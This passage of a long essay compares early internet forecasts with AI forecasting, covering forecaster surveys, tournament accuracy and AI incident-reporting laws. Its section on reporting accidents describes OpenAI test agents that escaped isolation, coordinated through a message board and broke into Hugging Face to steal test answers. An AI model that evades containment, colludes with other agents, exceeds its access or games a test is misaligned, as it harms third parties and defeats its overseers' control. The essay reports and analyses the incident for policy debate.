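The specialists' lack of influence explains why their warnings changed little, but not why they left out how large the harms would be or when they would occur. Some of the specialists were also insiders. The manager of ARPANET sat on the steering group of Ware's 1970 task force, and Summers had just left the Treasury when he and DeLong warned about dominant firms. Bliss and colleagues quote James P. Anderson, who told the US Air Force in 1972 that there would be "no simple measures" to secure a system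 later unless its designers had built security in from the start. For decades afterward, software companies sold products and then patched them, because customers rarely paid extra for security.

Forecasts of harms may have been less precise partly because estimating the size of a harm takes data, staff and time, and the influential people who could have paid for that work mostly had other priorities.

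### Information and emotion

Cascio's view that futurists treated the internet as a technology for information fits the early record well. The only prediction about online chat in Book and Frontani's collection is that it could never replace meeting in person. They also report that Berners-Lee worried when the Mosaic browser added pictures, partly because he disliked the recreational use of what he saw as a serious medium. Someone who imagines a system for exchanging documents will ask whether the documents are accurate and free to read, but may not ask how people will feel after reading them.

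The evidence was available, though. Cascio told Vogels and colleagues that futurists had not recognised how important early chat programs such as IRC and ICQ were. But several predictions in Book and Frontani's collection did concern "flames", hostile public messages between users, and one analyst thought they might make the whole network "basically collapse" as discussion groups closed their doors.

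That analyst foresaw the hostility but expected it to drive people away. Later evidence suggests that it also attracts attention. In 2021, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden studied about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing political side came with 67 percent higher odds that people would share the post. Shares don't measure harm, but a company that earns money from attention has little reason to discourage such posts.

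Forecasters who overlooked emotion also missed benefits. Cascio called the amount of creative work people now publish, in videos, podcasts and memes, a pleasant surprise.

### Merton's five causes

The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the general problem in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, summarise the five causes he gave. Each has an example among the internet cases or in Merton's own article:

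- **Ignorance.** People lack knowledge or experience, or don't investigate enough. Boese could hardly have studied the effects of personalised feeds in 2007, when few people used them.
- **Error.** People reason badly from what they know. Lockhart in 1983 and the Commerce Department in 1998 both assumed that customers who worried about privacy would stay away.
- **"Imperious immediacy of interest".** People want the intended result so much that they don't consider others. The Commerce Department recalled the damage of the Industrial Revolution and then advised governments to avoid extensive regulation.
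- **Basic values.** People act on a principle and don't weigh the results. Barlow argued that governments had no right to rule the network, whatever might happen there.
- **Self-defeating prophecy.** A prediction changes behaviour and so fails to come true. Merton's example was Karl Marx, whose forecast of growing misery encouraged workers to organise and so helped to prevent it.

Merton's unanticipated consequences include good ones as well as bad ones, and ignorance and error should make both about equally hard to foresee. Eagerness for a result and commitment to a principle better explain why people overlooked harms in particular, because the result people are eager for is nearly always one they consider good.

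Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences. Most people now say "unintended", but a consequence can be unintended even if someone foresaw it. Facebook did not intend Cambridge Analytica to obtain its users' data, but a government committee had described that kind of leak in 1973. Do and colleagues quote Parvin and Pollock, who argue that the looser word lets people "abdicate responsibility" for consequences that were easy to foresee.

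### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people usually learn what is wrong with a technology too late, when changing it has become expensive and slow. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

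Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not have predicted its effects on air quality or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were plain, but other technologies had grown up around the car and would have to change with it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, a technology's effects are hard to predict early because it is still changing and its effects show only as it spreads.

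Section 230 fits the dilemma well. Congress passed it in 1996, when few companies depended on it and the debate was mainly about pornography. Large companies have since built their businesses on it. Late changes can be expensive in engineering too. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report in which a US standards agency found that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design.

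Privacy fits Collingridge's dilemma less well. In 1973 the committee on personal records described the harms and proposed a general law when few companies yet kept large computer files on people. Collingridge's defenders could reply that his claim was narrower. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that not enough can be known early on "to warrant controlling" a technology. A warning that doesn't estimate the size of the harm may indeed not justify much control. But how much evidence a law needs is a political decision, and in 1973 Sweden decided differently from the United States.

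Croy's main objection is that prediction is a matter of degree. He argues that people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car, because by 1990 people had decades of experience with cars. Internet forecasters in 1995 were somewhere in between, since they had seen telephones, cable television and CompuServe, but no network that hundreds of millions of people could publish on.

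### What technologists say about their own work

Do and colleagues asked 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities how they thought about the side effects of their inventions. All had built working systems, and 18 described at least one time their research had unintended consequences. All 20 said it was important to consider such effects, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

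They gave several reasons:

- Thinking about harm took time away from publishing, on which their careers depended.
- Some relied on the university boards that review research on human subjects, although US rules bar those boards from considering effects on society at large.
- Several thought that good intentions made harm less likely, or that too few people would use their work for it to matter.
- Many did not know how to go about it. One called it "extremely difficult" to predict problems without seeing a system in use, which is close to Collingridge's argument.

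One scientist worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people. He had not thought about this beforehand, and said of the agency's interest, "that is kind of why they were funding us". The sponsor may well have wanted the effect that others would call a harm.

The study is small, and Do and colleagues chose participants for variety, so the counts do not represent the profession. It also can't show that more thought would have revealed the harms, but it shows that people can sincerely value foresight in jobs that leave no time for it.

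Bliss and colleagues go further and argue that many bad effects are "willfully unforeseen", meaning a proper analysis would have found them but nobody did one. Companies reward employees for writing code that brings local benefits, and universities reward publications and grants. Developers also tend to work far from the people their products affect, who may see the problems easily. Their examples include mortgage software whose makers understood how it would raise lenders' profits but not how it could widen inequality.

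They do not measure how common this is, and the internet cases only partly support them. The accusation fits privacy, because Ware and the 1973 committee had already done much of the analysis. It fits social media feeds less well, since even Boese, who had studied online extremism for a decade, did not foresee them. The phrase itself is also a problem, because critics who say someone should have foreseen a harm have to judge how foreseeable it was, and hindsight bias distorts that judgement.

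### How much of the pattern comes from the scoring

Alternatively, forecasters may have treated benefits and harms much more evenly than people now think, and later critics may have scored them unfairly. This could have happened in several ways, not all of which would bias the comparison in the same direction.

Hindsight bias makes people who missed a harm look careless, because readers who know about Cambridge Analytica will see a prediction of it in any early sentence about data and manipulation.

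People also forget false alarms. Of the twenty imaginary harms above, two would happen on average. If twenty critics had each predicted a different one, people would remember the two who were right, and warnings would seem reliable even though 90 percent had failed. Something like this has happened to the real forecasts. Critics who say that forecasters missed the harms rarely mention the internet collapse predicted for 1996, the warnings about terrorists with keyboards, or the devastating attack that two-thirds of the experts surveyed by Fox and colleagues expected by 2014.

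Averting a harm makes a good warning look like a false alarm. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and little went wrong. People now disagree about whether the warning was a panic or a success. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired. Spam is a clearer case. It still makes up nearly half of all email, but it did not destroy the network, partly because engineers responded to complaints by building filters.

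Critics also tend to describe benefits broadly and harms in detail. "People will shop online" counts as a correct forecast whatever they buy and whoever sells it, but few would give the same credit to a forecaster who predicted only that "people will misuse the network". If both kinds of forecast had to be as specific as "teenagers will compare themselves with friends on their phones", most of the benefit forecasts would fail too, as the 1982 forecast of automatic orders for paper towels did.

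Unfair scoring can explain much of the early forecasters' reputation, but it can't explain why they quantified benefits but not harms, because they made that choice before anyone could score their forecasts.

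## Lessons for forecasting artificial intelligence and other new technologies

Forecasters of artificial intelligence now put numbers on harms as well as benefits, which the internet's early forecasters rarely did. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, has asked hundreds of experts how likely certain AI harms are, how large they would be and when they would come. Several states have also begun to require reports of AI accidents. These efforts offer a test of the advice people usually draw from the internet's history, which is to estimate the chance of broad classes of harm, ask people without a stake, write down what would count as being wrong, fund ways to detect and reverse harm, and expect trouble from business models and misuse.

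### Estimating classes of harm

Forecasters may be able to estimate how likely it is that at least one of many possible harms will happen, even if they can't say which. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. If such an event did happen, experts gave it an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Combined with their 62 percent estimate, this implies about a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031.

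The panel also made forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next round, which covered benefits in the same way.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
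|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

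A "catastrophe" here kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Moving from slow to rapid progress adds four percentage points to the chance of one by 2050, or about 33 million expected deaths (0.04 × 0.1 × 8.2 billion). If the number of lives saved each year from the three diseases grew steadily to 1.15 million by 2050, the total would be about 14 million. This comparison leaves out every other gain, including longer lives, so it doesn't settle whether rapid progress is worth the risk. But nobody could have made even a rough comparison like this for the internet in 1998.

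The four percentage points are also the weakest part of the sum, because nobody can check them. Even the more modest forecast is hard to test. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a major harm event by 2031 at 4 percent, against the experts' 16 percent, and no such event happens. A reader who trusted both equally in 2026 should still give the experts a 47 percent chance of being right (0.84 / (0.84 + 0.96)). A single forecast of a rare event therefore gives little evidence about who is right. The cybercrime forecasts are easier to test because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025, double the figure for 2022, and the 1991 committee on computer security could have forecast such losses if anyone had been adding them up.

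### How the 2022 tournament scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT opened to the public, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known.

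Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each put on what actually happened on four questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
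| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each is treated as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score (lower is better) is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Forecasting 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

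Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Assuming no change works well when many questions concern rare events that don't happen. As the twenty imaginary harms showed, a good average score is weak evidence that a forecaster will spot the important exceptions.

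The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on this century's risks. Readers therefore can't yet use a forecaster's record on benchmarks or hydrogen prices to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

AI has continued to surprise forecasters. In August and September 2025, 277 experts took part in *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's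 AI ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem," Understanding AI). The median forecast was on the correct side of 50 percent, but spreading that 60 percent evenly over the years to 2040 would have given the first fourteen months only about 5 percent.

Another LEAP forecast, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was nearly reached even sooner. In April 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

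In a separate contest about 2025 with 413 entrants, forecasts erred in both directions. AI improved faster than the average forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. But public concern about AI grew more slowly than the average entrant expected, and some of the organisers' staff expected too much progress on tests of programming and research, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

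### People without a stake

People who stood to gain from the internet made most of the predictions that newspapers printed. Asking disinterested people instead could help, but the 2022 tournament suggests that it can also make some forecasts less accurate. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. They were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their forecasts may have reflected enthusiasm for their own field or knowledge of it, and a reader in 2022 couldn't have told which.

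The heads of AI companies, who have the largest stake, expect the fastest change. Murphy and colleagues write that most of their panel's forecasts fall "far short" of those leaders' warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person. On mathematics, the leaders' forecasts have so far looked more accurate than the panel's. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, which expects rapid progress, came 10th of the 413 entrants in the contest about 2025.

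Combining forecasts worked better in the tournament than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The group's median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

Pooling forecasts doesn't help if every forecaster leaves out the same thing. The engineers and executives who discussed feeds before 2010 had less contact with harassment than the people who later suffered it, and technical experts may have similar gaps now. LEAP's groups disagree on one such subject, with about two-thirds of both experts and the public expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with only half of superforecasters. Superforecasters have no obvious stake in the answer, but they don't necessarily know more about relationships.

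### Saying what would count as wrong

Metcalfe moved the threshold for an internet collapse after the year he was forecasting had begun. The institute tries to prevent such changes by publishing the conditions for scoring a forecast beforehand. In its LEAP survey, it asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this, because the company had already released the models. A more lenient scorer, like the one who first accepted Heinlein's radar prediction, might have counted it.

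Forecasts can be misread even when the question is worded precisely. In 2025 LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on an online forum, pointed out that these are different quantities. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Readers of the Pew surveys also confused shares with probabilities.

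Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", raise a more basic objection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that people may be unable to tell whether artificial general intelligence exists even after someone has built it. They would put more effort into measuring what is happening now, since people disagree even about how fast AI is spreading. LEAP gets around the problem by asking when most of its own panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives that an 80 percent chance before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050. The answer can be scored, but it measures the panel's opinion.

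Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves made some checkable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that top human forecasters on the website Metaculus beat AI systems by a large margin in four quarterly tournaments, and still led in May 2026, though the AI systems were improving. Much stronger models have come out since then.

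### Catalogues of past harms

Do and colleagues interviewed computer scientists and found that none of them used the existing tools for anticipating side effects, such as decks of cards with questions about ethics. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested a different aid, a searchable collection of things that had already gone wrong.

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes software that collects articles from publications such as *Wired* and The Verge and uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to pick out those that report an undesirable consequence of a technology. The model summarises the consequence in a few lines and files it under the part of life affected, such as health, equality or politics. Users browse the summaries as cards and can open the original articles. The collection had about 5,700 summaries at the time.

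In one study, nine computer scientists listed the bad consequences they could think of in their broader field, such as social media, then searched online, and then used BLIP. BLIP added an average of seven consequences to those they had already listed. In a second study, six researchers looked for consequences relevant to their own projects. All six found several, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

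These results are encouraging, but they come from 15 people. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and Pang and colleagues didn't test whether the consequences later occurred or whether anyone built a safer system. BLIP also depends on what reporters have noticed, so while it would have been excellent for someone designing a social network in 2015, it would have been of little help in 2004 to anyone trying to foresee the effects of feeds that did not yet exist. Like the diagram of car faults, a long catalogue might also make users too confident that it is complete.

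Other ways of anticipating a technology's effects have weaknesses too. Some AI conferences asked researchers to write statements on the wider impact of their work, but Pang and colleagues cite a review which found that the statements focused more on benefits than harms. Language models asked to suggest possible harms gave rather generic answers when they were shown few or no examples.

### Reporting accidents

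Even if nobody can list a technology's harms beforehand, governments can try to learn about them early. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which acting too soon may entrench bad rules and waiting may expose people to serious harm. California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, is an attempt to produce the missing evidence about the most advanced ("frontier") AI models.

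California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours.

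In July 2026, OpenAI had an accident while testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that would normally block hacking. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board they used, and 700 joined the attack.

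Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI did not have to report it. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", because it had caused no death, injury or catastrophe of the kind the law describes. The law's definition also includes models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

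So legislators had anticipated the general danger, loss of control, and still drafted a rule that missed its first prominent example. Cable privacy codes had failed in a similar way when the web replaced cable services. This time the correction started within weeks:

- In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported.
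- In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, writes that these revive the "kill switch" from a tougher bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.
- That month Newsom also signed a law to certify independent organisations that check AI models for safety risks, according to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

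New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. But its definition of an incident is similar, so the July break-in might not have counted under that law either. The reports will also be exempt from New York's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Confidentiality may make companies more candid and keep useful details from attackers, but the secrecy around the 1970 report on computer security is a poor precedent.

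Reversing a technology's harms is harder than detecting them. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and a government can order it to do so, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Switching a system off may not undo its effects either, as the experiment with X's algorithm showed. A kill switch works much better against a runaway system than against a slow change in how people behave, and most of the internet's harms came from such slow changes.

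### Business models and misuse

The internet's history suggests asking who profits from a product and who might abuse it. LEAP's panelists expect criminals to use AI to commit more fraud, through faked voices and videos and personalised messages. Chatbots that flatter their users resemble social media feeds that reward anger. In both cases, a company that wants people to keep using its product has a weak incentive to fix the problem.

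But forecasters who look for misuse also raise false alarms. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this had not happened. AI companions, and the delusions that some users develop after long conversations with chatbots, surprised most observers. As with the internet, forecasters had focused on information and overlooked how people would respond emotionally to the technology.

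Neither corporate greed nor malicious users explain the Hugging Face attack well. No criminal directed it, and OpenAI did not profit from it. "There was no human in the loop, it was not intended," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Fortune, 2026). Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to test carelessly, but someone who looked only for those causes would have missed the agents' own part in the attack.

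### Where the internet comparison holds and where it breaks

| | Internet, 1990s | AI, 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned of harm | Specialists and critics, seldom the companies selling it | Independent experts and the developers' own leaders |
| Form of the warnings | Mostly harm named only | Often a probability, a size and a date |
| How companies sold it | Hopeful promises to households | Often a warning to businesses not to fall behind |
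| First broad duty to report accidents | 2022, 31 years after the National Research Council recommended collecting reports | 2025, three years after ChatGPT |
| What forecasters did better | Equipment than effects | Capabilities than effects, though they underestimated capabilities |
| Main worry about control | People and companies using the network | Also systems that act on their own |

The third row comes from Kate Flach's 2025 TIME essay, *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom*. Flach writes that companies in the 1990s promised leisure, convenience and progress because they had to overcome fears of pornography and fraud before families would bring the web home. The contrast isn't complete, because Bill Gates was already warning in 1996 that poor and rural people without computers would be "left behind".

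AI's dangers have been loudly publicized, but the warnings haven't always led to action. According to Fortune, people often dismissed predictions of AI systems escaping control as alarmist until it happened, and some security experts thought only a real accident would move governments. This looks more like the response to Ware and the Morris worm than like an improvement in foresight.

The comparison between the internet and AI holds best for forecasts of the technology's effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay's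 technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such cases that society should treat AI like electricity or the internet. They describe four stages between an invention and its effects: researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can take decades. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are well known.

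They argue that because harm arrives through this chain, people have many chances to intervene, and prediction matters less than resilience, the capacity to notice trouble and adapt. They also think that keeping AI under control requires no scientific breakthrough. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would do damage, for instance by concentrating AI in a few hands.

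oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that they may be nearly right about jobs in 2035. The objection is to a step in the reasoning. From the fact that effects arrive gradually, *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because effects could be gradual only at first. The disagreement is about which past cases count as comparable, and, as with the speed of internet adoption, the data can't settle that choice.

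The July attack is a more direct test of one claim. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed". OpenAI had not released most of the agents involved, but the attack still harmed other companies. A defender could reply that connecting agents to a system with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation, an ordinary engineering remedy, would have stopped them. The point about isolation is reasonable, but this definition of deployment would cover any use at all, and a regulator who waited for a public release would have acted too late.

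The internet has also carried the risk of software spreading beyond its maker's control, as the Morris worm did when it damaged strangers' computers. But the worm followed fixed instructions and could use only the weaknesses Morris had chosen, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate that their developers had not planned. The internet's record is a good guide to how companies, users and legislators will respond to AI, but a much weaker guide to what the systems themselves may do.

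The two camps often support the same first steps. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. People who fear superintelligence also want accident reports. The camps disagree about anything that would slow development, because only those who fear superintelligence think there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

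### Long-range forecasts

That disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can forecast AI decades ahead. Karnofsky thinks the older futurists' record is good enough to take arguments about AI's long-run importance seriously, while Luu thinks it is too poor to rely on a confident forecast.

The new evidence gives both Karnofsky and Luu some support. Kokotajlo's essay and the tournament's AI questions suggest that careful people, especially those who know the field, can make useful forecasts about technology a few years ahead, and that they may well err on the side of caution. But neither source covers more than five years or shows that anyone can foresee the technology's effects. Karnofsky's argument also depends less on precise forecasts than it seems to, because a 5 percent chance of catastrophe can justify spending money on precautions even if the estimate is rough. Such an estimate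 is a much weaker reason for a measure that would be costly and hard to undo, so Luu's scepticism ought to count when such measures are considered.

The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence since the 1990s, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.
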